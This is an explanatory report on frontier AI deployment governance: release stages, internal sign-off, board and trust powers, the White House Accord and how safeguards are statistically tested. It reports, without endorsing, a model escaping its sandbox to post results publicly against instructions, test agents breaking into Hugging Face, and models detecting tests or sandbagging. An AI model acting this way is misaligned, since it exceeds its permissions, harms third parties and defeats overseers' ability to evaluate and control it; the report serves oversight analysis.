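# Who decides when a frontier AI model is ready to deploy

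## What is being decided when a lab calls a model ready?

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models in existence at a given time. A handful of companies build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and for each new model someone has to decide who may use it, for what, and from when. Deployment means putting a model to use, whether inside or outside the developer's company. Developers mostly decide the timing themselves, using criteria they set. The effects extend beyond the company, for example to a hospital whose software contains a flaw that the model can find, or to a firm whose servers the model breaks into during a test.

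A developer may call the same model ready four or five times, each time for a different set of users, although the word "ready" suggests a single decision. It cannot reverse all of these decisions. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) describes a repeated process in which the developer assesses the risk, adds protections and assesses again. If the risk is still too high, the developer adds more protections, halts the deployment or recalls a model already in use. Which of these timing decisions may the developer, or its safety team, make alone, and which need someone else's agreement?

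### The stages, and which of them a developer can undo

Training sets a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. In reinforcement learning, a later part of training, the model attempts tasks and the training program adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behavior more likely. Many of those tasks involve writing and running code, so a model can act on real computers before anyone has put it to use. This puts the developer at risk, along with anyone whose systems those computers can reach. Developers can interrupt training fairly easily. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the company's newest models and a longer hold on its largest planned run. The company restarted that run on 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026).

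Internal deployment means that a developer's own staff and systems use a model before, or without, its release. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) prefer a wider definition that also includes models already on sale if they do privileged work, such as writing the developer's training code. The narrower definition matters more for questions of timing because it covers a period when few outsiders know the model exists. Developers sometimes treat internal deployment as a separate decision. Anthropic, for example, held a 24-hour review, its first of the kind, before it let staff use Claude Mythos Preview widely.

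A company can cut off its own staff's access to a model in minutes, but that may be too late to undo some of what the model has done. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model, then in limited internal use, that worked on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told it to post its results only on an internal channel. The model got round the restrictions of its sandbox (a sealed-off computing environment) and posted them on a public code-sharing site, as the contest's rules asked. OpenAI quickly closed the post, but other contestants had read it, and six later record entries cite it. Fortunately, the post revealed nothing worse than a clever training method. After this and other incidents, OpenAI paused access to the model, built new tests and monitoring, and later restored limited use.

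In a restricted release, the developer gives access only to chosen outside users, such as security teams or vetted partners. The usual reason is to give defenders a head start, which is why Anthropic said it limited Mythos Preview to a small number of partners. The developer knows who the approved users are and can revoke any account, but it is less sure who else gets in. Just Security's *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed* noted that within weeks there were reports of unauthorised users with access to Mythos Preview.

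General release opens the model to any customer or member of the public. OpenAI took that step on 3 September 2026 with GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls its most capable broadly deployed model. It limited the most advanced cybersecurity functions to a small group of testers, so the model was at two stages of release at once. General release exposes everyone to some of the risk, including people who never use the product. Yet the developer keeps a good deal of control as long as the model runs on its own servers. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists how a host can monitor use, limit its rate, revoke access, update safeguards, investigate abuse, and discontinue the model. Anthropic, for example, switched off its Fable 5 model for all users in June 2026 after a US government order, as TechCentral's *US government puts GPT-5.6 behind closed doors*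 reported. Switching a model off does not undo an intrusion already carried out with its help, and it presumably becomes more disruptive as customers build their work around the model.

Publishing the weights, which lets anyone download the model and run it, is the step a developer cannot reverse at all. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) states that the developer cannot roll back all existing copies or make users install a fix. The host's controls no longer apply to downloaded copies, and anyone who has one can retrain it, remove its safety mechanisms and pass it on without the developer's knowledge. Publishing the weights also has real benefits, such as private use, independent audit and less dependence on a few firms. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) therefore proposes a tiered approach, in which the degree of openness depends on demonstrated safety and the context of use.

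Developers can work up to publishing a model's weights in stages. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) places researcher-only access and other gated forms between a hosted service and open weights, and recommends widening access gradually so that developers and defenders can monitor uptake. The classic example is GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in stages in 2019. But staging can inform the release decision only until the weights are published. After that, the developer can use what it learns for its next model, but hardly for this one.

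### Ready by whose measure?

Suppose a developer has built a model called Heron, which is very good at finding security flaws in software. (Heron and its numbers are invented.) The developer has a safety framework, a published policy on which safeguards each capability requires. Heron's skill requires strong safeguards, so the developer adds filters that block requests for attacks and invites outside specialists to try to break them. After the specialists have tried for two weeks without success, the responsible executive signs off. This is developer readiness, the developer's judgement that a model and its safeguards meet the developer's own criteria.

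A small company maintains the records software used by 300 hospitals, and it needs four months to get a repair installed everywhere. After Heron's general release, honest customers use it to search for flaws in their own systems, and the company starts to receive thirty valid reports a week. It publishes repairs as fast as it can, but each one shows a competent attacker where the flaw was before most of the hospitals have installed it. Patients' records are therefore in more danger than before, even though every safeguard on Heron works as intended. The government's testing centre had Heron for five days but had nobody free to examine it.

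That case lacked institutional readiness, which is the ability of governments, defenders, evaluators and other bodies to test a model, absorb its effects and respond to harm. The institutions could also be ready when the developer is not. In that scenario, the maintainer has had a year to prepare and can install repairs overnight, the testing centre has finished its work, and an emergency line is staffed. The developer then discovers that its latest round of training has left Heron prone to working around restrictions during long tasks, or that too many employees can copy the weights.

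Someone can decide that a model meets the condition of developer readiness, even if the standard is private. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary safety framework, acknowledges that developers may differ a lot in what they consider good risk assessment and mitigation. Nobody in particular is responsible for institutional readiness, and the developer can do only so much about it. It cannot make hospitals install repairs, but it can tell institutions what is coming, which they need to know before they can prepare.

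Readiness also depends on the stage of release. The institutions around Heron might cope well with a restricted release to the maintainer and ten firms like it, and that release would help prepare them for a general one. In *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), an economic model of open-weight release, the value of giving defenders early access depends on defender coverage (roughly, how many of them it reaches) and on whether attackers can get a comparable model elsewhere. A three-month head start for ten firms would do little for other firms, and it would be worth less to everyone if a rival published an equally good model in the second month.

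### Five powers over timing

People who call for "oversight" of a release may mean any of five different powers. The power to decide lets its holder move a model to its next stage. A veto lets its holder block that move for as long as they choose, but not order it. A power to delay lets its holder block the move only for a fixed time or until a named condition is met. A right to advise lets its holder give the decider an opinion, which the decider may reject. A right to be informed lets its holder learn of the plan but gives them no further power over it.

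*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) draws the sharpest distinction between the power to stop a system and any lesser power. Someone who may only recommend a halt, request a delay or publish concerns does not have control as the paper defines it. At most laboratories, according to the paper, outsiders can ask, warn or publish but cannot stop anything. CAISI, the US Commerce Department's AI testing centre, is one such outsider. It tests unreleased models under agreements with five developers, as The Decoder reported in *US government now has pre-release access to AI models* (May 2026). This gives it a right to be informed and a chance to advise.

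A government request can work much like a formal power to delay a release. OpenAI, for example, limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 models to vetted partners because the US government asked it to. If a developer refuses such a request, though, the government must find other leverage or give in, whereas someone with a veto could still block the release.

Suppose that no law applies in Heron's case and that the company has written fairly careful rules for itself. The powers might then be divided as follows.

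| Stage | Decides | Can veto | Can delay | Can advise | Knows beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Head of research | Chief executive | Nobody | Safety team | Project staff |
| Internal deployment | Chief executive | Nobody | Safety team, for one day | Safety team | Staff |
| Restricted release | Chief executive | Nobody | Safety team, until its tests are complete | Safety team, invited testers | Staff, invited testers, chosen partners |
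| General release | Chief executive | Board | Safety team, until its tests are complete | Safety team, invited testers, partners | Staff, invited testers, partners |
| Publication of weights | Chief executive | Board | Safety team, until its tests are complete | Safety team, invited testers, partners | Staff, invited testers, partners |

The company wrote every entry in the table and can change any of them whenever it wants. The outsiders listed are there by invitation and can only advise. The hospitals are not listed. As this report uses the term, a developer makes a timing decision "alone" when it has the power to decide and nobody outside it can veto or delay the decision. Heron's developer decides alone at all five stages. The only decision its safety team can make alone is to wait, and only for as long as the company's rules allow.

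How much each power matters depends on whether the step can be reversed. If an evaluator learns of a restricted release a day late, they can still object, and the developer can still revoke the accounts. But if the developer has published the weights, it can't take them back, and the evaluator can only criticize the release publicly. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue more generally that when nobody can reverse a decision, control exists only if somebody can prevent or constrain it beforehand.

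### Why release is only one checkpoint

A model can do damage well before its launch, though public argument tends to focus on the launch. In July 2026, AI agents under test at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. Fortune (2026) reported that an unreleased model, which OpenAI has not named, played a key part alongside GPT-5.6 Sol, and that OpenAI did not know of the intrusion until a week after it happened. The question of releasing the unnamed model had never come up, and OpenAI has since deactivated it. Rosenbacke and colleagues recount that engineers had noticed an earlier warning sign, some unauthorised traffic in May, but understood its significance only after an audit in July.

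OpenAI's own retrospective tests suggest that the safeguards then in place on its public products would have prevented the attack. If that is right, OpenAI had protected others better from its customers' use of its models than from its own experiments.

Theft can also cause harm early. Someone who steals the weights during internal use has practically the same thing as someone who downloads published weights, and the developer cannot recall either copy. A theft can therefore make the most reversible stages as irreversible as publishing the weights, without any decision by the company. For models that could greatly speed up AI research, Anthropic's policy recommends protection against the strongest plausible attackers and controls on the company's own insiders, including the chief executive.

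A model in internal use may also shape its successors. Charnock and colleagues point out that a model that pursues unintended goals, or that an intruder has tampered with, could distort safety research, plant weaknesses in code or poison the next model's training data. A review on launch day would have to catch all of this after it had happened. Rosenbacke and colleagues describe release as the last of potentially hundreds of decisions, and some of the earlier ones seem routine, such as which tests to run and which incidents to file as minor.

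This affects the point at which outsiders should intervene. Just Security's article argues for a public power to pause a deployment, which would apply only when a developer wants to make a model broadly available. That would leave research alone, but it would have done nothing about the attack on Hugging Face. Toh (2026), in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI*, argues that safeguards must cover risky uses behind closed doors as well as public releases. Existing law may support this more than one would expect. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, reviews more than 20 legal texts and finds that in most of them "deploy" could mean more than public or commercial release.

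The best argument for leaving the early stages to developers is that limited use shows them what their tests have missed. OpenAI cites the contest episode as evidence. It had not foreseen that behaviour, but saw it because the deployment was small and monitored, and built better tests as a result. If every internal step needed an outsider's consent, some of that learning would come later or not at all. But the argument depends on the steps being small and reversible and on somebody watching closely, and the traffic that OpenAI's engineers saw in May went unexplained until July.

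## Who inside a lab signs off on a release?

At Heron's fictional developer, the chief executive decides and the board can veto a general release. Real developers divide the work in roughly the same way but use more committees. Specialists test the model and report their findings, which a panel or a designated officer reviews. One or two senior executives then give the sign-off, the recorded decision that a model may move to its next stage of use. The companies differ mainly in who can reverse that decision and how much anyone else learns about the disagreements behind it.

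### The chain of decision

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, compares the published safety frameworks of twelve companies. The five most relevant here, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, all set conditions for halting a deployment, and all but xAI also set conditions for halting development. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it, but the developers still write the contents.

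Anthropic's row in the table follows the version in force since July 2026. The other rows follow the 2025 editions, and some of those companies may well have changed their procedures since.

| Developer and document | Recommends | Decides | Can overrule | Publishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4 (8 July 2026) | Internal specialists | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Board and Long-Term Benefit Trust, in one situation | Risk Report every three to six months, with redactions |
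| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework 2 (April 2025) | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or a delegate | Board, through its Safety and Security Committee | Test results with major releases |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework 3.0 (September 2025) | Staff who write the safety case | Internal governance body | No separate body named | Model cards |
| Meta, Frontier AI Framework (February 2025) | Research and product teams, other reviewers | Leadership team | No separate body named | Model cards and research papers |
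| xAI, Risk Management Framework (August 2025) | "Risk owners" for particular dangers | No separate body named | No separate body named | Benchmark results |

Anthropic's procedure centres on the Risk Report, which assesses all its publicly deployed models and some internal ones. Specialists draft the report and ask colleagues to look for weaknesses. The draft and the colleagues' comments then go to the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy. These two decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether the plans that depend on it can go ahead. After approving it, they send everything, including the comments, to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees who can elect most of the board.

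The board and the Trust must give their approval, in addition to the two executives, when what Anthropic calls a marginal risk analysis plays a major role in the decision. In this situation, Anthropic has concluded that AI systems like its own pose a high risk across the industry, but wants to go ahead partly because its rivals would impose much of that risk anyway. This seems a good place for a veto, because every developer can argue at the same time that others will do it anyway. However, the policy does not name anyone other than the two executives to judge whether the argument played a major role.

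The veto also applies to the Risk Report, but Anthropic does not write one for each release. If it releases a significantly more capable model between reports, it publishes a separate analysis. The policy does not require the board or the Trust to approve that analysis, so the chief executive and the officer can release the model on their own authority. For the most capable models in internal use, the next Risk Report must cover whether the decision to deploy them still seems reasonable. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) has a section on the review before internal deployment and another in which Claude, the company's own model, reviews the risk assessment.

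Earlier versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy left the executives less discretion. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* says that Anthropic had committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. The February 2026 rewrite replaced most of this with a requirement that the company make and publish arguments. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi called the result a plan of action that the company can change whenever it likes, and concluded that it depends on trust. He thought that few of its provisions matter, but that these include the points at which the executives, the board and the Trust can block a major advance.

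OpenAI's framework provides a clearer route of appeal. The Safety Advisory Group, a panel of staff, reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation. The chief executive or a delegate decides, and the board can reverse the decision. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the attorneys general of Delaware and California secured the power of the board's Safety and Security Committee to halt a release. The advisory group has more authority over what the company tests for than over what it does with the results. According to METR, the group approves the threat models, which describe how a model might cause severe harm and form the basis for OpenAI's capability thresholds.

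When a Google DeepMind model reaches one of the company's thresholds, an internal governance body must accept its safety case before general release. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use. At Meta, a leadership team approves releases and can also ask for more tests or stronger safeguards. xAI's framework deals mostly with numerical tests. A specialist who is overruled at one of these three companies can presumably still go to senior management, but none of their frameworks provides anything like OpenAI's board committee.

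### What a safety team can do

Suppose that three days before Heron's general release, a tester finds a way around its filters that works one time in five. Her team may delay the release only until its tests are complete. Once she finishes the test and reports that the filters fail, the team can no longer delay the release, and she can only make recommendations.

Executives may well accept her recommendation, because they depend on the safety team for nearly everything they know about a model's dangers. The team also largely chooses which tests to run and how to describe the results. Most chief executives would probably fix Heron's filters. The question is what she can do if her chief executive decides that one time in five is acceptable.

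Anthropic's staff can report a suspected breach of its Responsible Scaling Policy, anonymously if they prefer, to the Responsible Scaling Officer or to an executive outside that officer's reporting line. The company must investigate and update the board quarterly, and it must notify the board promptly if it substantiates a report that involves a material safety risk. Since early 2026, staff have also been able to ask informally whether something might be a violation, according to the policy's public change log (Anthropic, 2026). But these channels are for breaches of the policy, and executives who follow every step do not breach it by making a decision that a tester considers reckless.

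She can put her objection in writing, which carries more weight at Anthropic than it might elsewhere because internal comments on a Risk Report go to the board and the Trust. At least 200 employees also receive the report without redactions, so they can tell whether the public version leaves out something important. Until July 2026, all staff with regular clearance received the unredacted report. Anthropic then restricted access because some of the information was highly sensitive and the company was growing, but regular staff still see a version with few redactions.

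Refusing to sign can block a release only if the procedure requires that person's signature. A release will go ahead without an ordinary tester's signature. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer has more power because approving deployment decisions is one of the officer's listed duties. If the officer refuses, the policy's condition for going ahead is not met. The policy has no rule for resolving a disagreement between the officer and the chief executive, and it does not protect the officer from being replaced.

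Finally, an employee who objects to a release can take the matter outside the company. Jan Leike, who worked on safety at OpenAI, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products"; he then joined Anthropic. In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic with a warning that the labs were gambling with people's lives. Employees can also speak out without resigning. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that tests its alignment work, and who said publicly that the company does not yet have a plan to align superintelligence. Anthropic promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop such criticism. None of these statements is known to have blocked a release, and employees who resign give up any influence over the next one.

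Few people or bodies have a formal veto. Anthropic's officer has one in practice, its board and Trust have one in cases of marginal risk, and OpenAI's board has a general one. Everyone else relies on influence, which may be considerable but is very hard to measure from outside. A developer that never overrules its safety team may have a persuasive team or one that has learned not to object. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest counting how many decisions changed after a challenge, and they regard a power to stop as only a claim until someone has used or tested it. They would also have developers publish the name of anyone who overrides a warning, but reveal who gave the warning only to an outside supervisor.

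One model for release decisions is the rocket launch, where a single "no-go" from any station holds the countdown. A lab could give its safety staff the same power, but this would create problems. Safety researchers disagree about how dangerous a given model is, so the most cautious of them would in effect set the release date. Managers would also have a strong reason to hire people who rarely object. In a rocket launch, the staff at each station mostly check readings against limits set in advance, whereas much of what a safety team reports on a frontier model is a matter of judgement.

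### How independent are the overseers?

The best-known attempt by a board to overrule a chief executive was at OpenAI in November 2023. The directors, who had no duty to increase shareholders' profits, dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had lost their confidence. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* describes the pressure they then faced from Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, from venture capitalists, and from staff, many of whom held valuable shares. Altman returned five days later, and two of the directors who had dismissed him resigned.

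The dispute shows that a board with the legal power to dismiss a chief executive can still lose if employees and investors side with him. A board that expects to lose will presumably use its powers less often. But because the dispute was over confidence in Altman, we can't infer from it how a board would fare if it blocked a single release because of alarming test results, which staff might well support.

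Anthropic's general counsel told clients at the time that the same thing could not happen there. The main safeguard is the Trust, which is intended to have five trustees with no financial interest in the company and can elect and remove a majority of the directors. As NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out, the Trust cannot dismiss the chief executive itself, so it would have to act through the directors it elects. It receives regular briefings, and since April 2026 it can demand an outside review of a Risk Report and must approve the choice of reviewers. Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026) ends with commentary from the trustees.

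This independence has limits. Changes to the Responsible Scaling Policy need the board's approval, but the Trust has only a right to be consulted, even on a change to its own role. According to *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi's close reading of the company's stock market prospectus, the founders and employees can together overrule the Trust. If that is right, the groups that prevailed at OpenAI through public pressure could do so at Anthropic by voting. One could see this as a useful check on five trustees whom the public did not choose either, but it would make the Trust weakest when the founders and staff agree on a release and the trustees do not.

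The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026) reported that in October 2026 the members of the safety and risk committee of Anthropic's board were Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Neither works for Anthropic. The nominating committee is less independent. Because the Trust elects most of the directors, Anthropic counts as a "controlled company" under Nasdaq rules and doesn't have to have an independent nominating committee. It has used this exemption to give a seat on the committee to Daniela Amodei, its president and the chief executive's sister.

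The information overseers receive, and when they receive it, matters as much as who appoints them. Anthropic requires an outside review when a model has crossed its threshold for automated AI research and the public version of the Risk Report omits important information, or when the Trust requests one. The reviewers receive the report within a week of the board and the Trust receiving it, and then have 30 days to comment publicly. Their comments may therefore come after the decision, though Anthropic hopes to get them beforehand eventually. In a separate yearly review, an outside party checks whether the company followed its own procedures, but not whether its decisions were good.

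In some cases, a company has been the only judge of its own lapses. In 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had finished a round of tests three days late and that some tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. Anthropic, which had found these lapses itself, judged the risk minimal. It then relaxed its rule, perhaps rightly, by extending the interval between tests from three months to six so that staff would not have to rush them.

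### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives from six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* names them as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduces the text. Each company makes four commitments:

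1. It will run internal controls that monitor the abilities and alignment of its models during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and that keep the models from hacking into systems.
2. It will "empower an internal team" to make sure the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. It will work with an independent external auditor or evaluator, who assesses whether the controls work as intended.
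4. It will designate an independent committee of the board, which receives reports from the internal teams and the auditors and ensures that the company fixes what they find.

The first commitment covers training, so it applies to the period before release, when the attack on Hugging Face took place. But none of the four commitments gives anyone the power to approve or block a release. The internal team and the auditor both check the controls, and neither has to decide whether a model is ready. An auditor could truthfully report that every control works as intended on a model that should not be released. The board committee comes closest to having a veto, because ensuring that the company fixes a problem might mean holding a model back until it does. The text leaves that decision to each company.

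The Accord has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding". National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* notes that it imposes no penalties and that no federal agency supervises compliance. The Accord does not name the auditors or specify what they must test. An opinion article in Common Dreams, a progressive news site, argued that such self-regulation amounts to no regulation.

Others think it may bind the signatories indirectly. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that because the companies made their promises in public, agencies such as the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which acts against deceptive business practices, could punish those that break them. The audits would also leave a record that could help a court distinguish a reckless developer from an unlucky one. If the commitments become normal practice, courts might eventually apply the same standard to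 companies that never signed.

Suppose Heron's developer signs the Accord, announces that it has an external auditor and never hires one. The FTC could point to a false statement. Now suppose the developer does hire an auditor, who spends a week on the controls and approves them, and Heron then breaks into a hospital's systems. The Accord has no standard for deciding whether the controls were "robust". The Cato Institute asks who would decide, and whether a good audit would protect a company from legal action. It also worries that vague terms leave the executive branch free to punish companies it dislikes.

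The FTC argument therefore works best for outright falsehoods and poorly for most of what the Accord contains. It may work better for the safety frameworks, which include promises that an investigator could check, such as Anthropic's promise to show its full Risk Report to at least 200 employees. But a company can revise its framework to avoid breaking a promise, and the threat of enforcement gives it a reason to promise less. The FTC would also normally act after the release.

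The two sides also disagree about the auditors. The Cato Institute approves of letting each company choose its own, without a government licence, because licensing tends to make rules rigid. Rosenbacke and colleagues would consider an outsider independent only if the company neither pays nor directs them. Public companies pay the firms that audit their accounts, so payment alone doesn't necessarily make an audit worthless, but those auditors follow detailed standards that the Accord lacks.

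### What public shareholders change

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, but on paper this changed little for the people who sign off on releases. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* explains that the seven co-founders hold 50.1 per cent of the votes on general shareholder matters through a single special share. The ordinary shareholders hold the other 49.9 per cent, so they cannot outvote the founders. They also have no say in the majority of board seats, which the Trust fills. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh investors' interests against its stated mission and the interests of the people it affects. The company warned investors in its filing that its decisions might conflict with their financial interests, as The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* reported, so a shareholder who sues over a delayed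 release will have trouble claiming they were not warned.

The pressure is more likely to come from money the company has already promised to spend. Anthropic owes around $450 billion under cloud computing agreements that run seven to ten years, and it cannot cancel most of them, according to a Wall Street Journal report that thezvi quotes. He puts its total computing commitments at roughly $800 billion. The Common Dreams article argues that such contracts, combined with quarterly forecasts to shareholders, create a strong incentive against any pause, even one that the company's own safety researchers recommend. It adds that once ordinary people's pension funds hold the shares, millions of investors will have a reason to oppose any slowdown. But Anthropic held about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments in June 2026, so it could presumably afford a delay of a few weeks.

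Employees may matter more than outside investors. In 2023 OpenAI's staff had shares whose value depended on the outcome of the dispute, and they sided with Altman. At a listed company, staff, including those who test the models, can see every day what their shares are worth. Public investors may also affect the timing of releases without asking for anything. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, the day before it began presenting itself to investors, according to the dates in its *Announcements*. There is no evidence that one date determined the other, but an executive deciding on a release in such a week has one more reason to approve it.

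The first evidence since the listing suggests the opposite. On 30 November, eleven days after the shares began trading, Amodei announced that Anthropic had paused general releases of new advanced models and delayed the start of its next training run by six weeks. He called the delays costly, according to Scripps News, and by then the company's value had fallen to about $1.3 trillion, from $2 trillion on the first day. So a listed developer can hold back a model, at least when the chief executive wants to and the founders control the votes. A harder case would be a delay that the safety staff or the Trust want and the chief executive does not.

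## What must a model pass before a lab calls it ready?

Whoever signs off, the developer's safety framework should guide the decision in six steps. The developer names a threat and sets a capability threshold, the level of dangerous ability at which it must strengthen its safeguards. It then tests whether the model has reached that level, applies the matching safeguards, judges how much risk remains and records its decision. It takes the first two steps in advance so that it has less room to adjust the standard once it has a promising model to sell.

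### One threat, step by step

Chemical and biological weapons are the easiest threat to follow through these steps, because Anthropic and OpenAI each have two thresholds for them. The first step is to describe who might cause harm, and how. Anthropic's lower threshold concerns people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree. Its higher threshold concerns a team that has millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading universities, and lacks only a specialist who could design a new weapon, of whom there are a few hundred.

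OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) focuses on severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The current version dates from April 2025, and OpenAI (2026) said in May that it was still the foundation of its approach. The two companies' thresholds are as follows.

| Threshold | What the model can do | What the developer then plans or requires |
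|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, CB-1 | Significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds to make or obtain, and use, weapons that could do catastrophic damage | Keep its ASL-3 protections, or better ones |
| Anthropic, CB-2 | Replace the scarce experts whose absence is the main barrier to new weapons that could do as much harm as COVID-19 or more | Apply protections at least as strong to more kinds of use, and advise policymakers on early detection |
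| OpenAI, High | Give novices meaningful help in creating known threats | Have sufficient safeguards before deployment |
| OpenAI, Critical | Help an expert to create a highly dangerous new threat, or carry out all the engineering without a human | Have sufficient safeguards during development as well |

The labels CB-1 and CB-2 come from Anthropic's system cards, the documents it publishes with new models. ASL-3 is Anthropic's name for a package of protections that includes classifiers (programs that screen requests and answers for dangerous content), vetting of users who need exemptions, rewards for outsiders who find ways around the classifiers, and security for the model's weights. OpenAI uses High and Critical for other dangers too, including cyberattacks. A High model could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and a Critical one could create new ones.

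A developer can't ask a student to build a weapon and see whether it works, so it has to use substitute tests. It can give the model exam questions, have specialists grade the model's plans, or compare how well novices do harmless laboratory tasks with and without the model's help. Since October 2024, Anthropic has looked for an argument that the model is far enough from the threshold, rather than a pass mark on named tests, because fixed tests might miss new dangers or be stricter than the real danger warrants.

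Once the safeguards are in place, the developer judges the remaining risk. At CB-1, Anthropic recommends a strong argument that individuals and small teams "will not become significantly more likely" to cause a catastrophe by using the model or stealing its weights. OpenAI wants safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. Neither company quantifies these standards, so one executive might accept a filter that stops nine attempts in ten while another, applying the same wording, might want 999 in 1,000. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary on the 2025 edition, argues that the document is a weak commitment without a stated level of assurance.

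### What a few test runs can show

Numbers would help, but a developer needs many test runs to get useful ones. Suppose Heron's developer sets its cyberattack threshold at breaking into a realistic copy of a hospital network in half of attempts. Each attempt takes a day, so the testers run ten, and Heron succeeds in three. This result doesn't rule out a true success rate of half or more, because the 95% confidence interval, the range of true rates that fit the result reasonably well, runs from about 7% to 65%. Even if the true rate were 65%, Heron would succeed three times or fewer in about one in forty sets of ten attempts. With 30 successes in 100 attempts, the range would narrow to between 21% and 40%, and the developer could say with some confidence that Heron was below the threshold.

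Safeguards are harder to test because the developer wants to show that something almost never happens. If a filter has a chance p of failing on any one attempt, the chance of n attempts in a row without a failure is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the highest failure rate that would still produce a clean record one time in twenty. For large n, that rate is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Ten clean attempts therefore rule out only failure rates above roughly a quarter. The developer needs about 300 clean attempts to show that the rate is below 1%, and about 3,000 to show that it is below 0.1%. If one attempt fails, the developer needs about 470 in total to show that the rate is below 1%.

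Even if only 1% of attacks get past a filter, an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts has about a 63% chance of getting through at least once.

These calculations also assume that the test runs resemble real use, but attackers do not choose their requests at random. Once an attacker finds a wording that gets past the filter, it will probably work again, and others can copy it. Developers therefore search for such wordings themselves, as well as counting failures. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes an automated system that attacks the company's own biological-weapons classifiers. The company compared it with its bug bounties (paid searches by outsiders) from between April and September 2026, and concluded that it had met its goal of matching or exceeding them. This is good evidence that Anthropic now searches about as well as its several hundred bounty hunters,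 but much weaker evidence of what a government's specialists could find in a year.

Capability tests tend to understate risk, since a model that fails a task may have had poor instructions or too little time. Extra runs do not help if the model behaves differently when it recognises a test. Anthropic acknowledges in its policy that AI may increasingly be able to "detect and manipulate testing", and its August Risk Report lists as a limitation that such awareness may be more common than the company believes. OpenAI is developing tests for sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. If Heron can tell the copied network from a real one, 300 clean runs give an upper limit on how often it misbehaves in copied networks, and the developer would have to argue separately that the same limit holds in a hospital.

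Anthropic has been fairly open about how much these decisions depend on judgement. In February 2026 it decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold then in force for automating entry-level AI research work. It added that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

### When the estimate straddles the threshold

Anthropic replaced the entry-level threshold when it rewrote its policy later in February, and by November 2026 a result under the new threshold was too close to call. Under the current wording, Anthropic treats the threshold as met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if AI has probably caused a "dramatic acceleration", meaning twice the rate of progress the company would expect without much help from AI. In Anthropic's example, computing power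 and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, for a combined ninefold gain. Doubling the rate would fit two such years of progress into one, for an 81-fold gain.

METR spent 11 weeks investigating Anthropic's research, with access to internal data. It estimated that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* The estimate is just under the threshold, but the interval includes values well above and below it.

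People who had seen much of the evidence disagreed about what it meant. Anthropic's August report had put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), METR calculated 1.97 from figures in the unredacted version and thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by 15 July, though most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR researcher Ajeya Cotra wrote after METR's later report that Anthropic seemed to have crossed it already.

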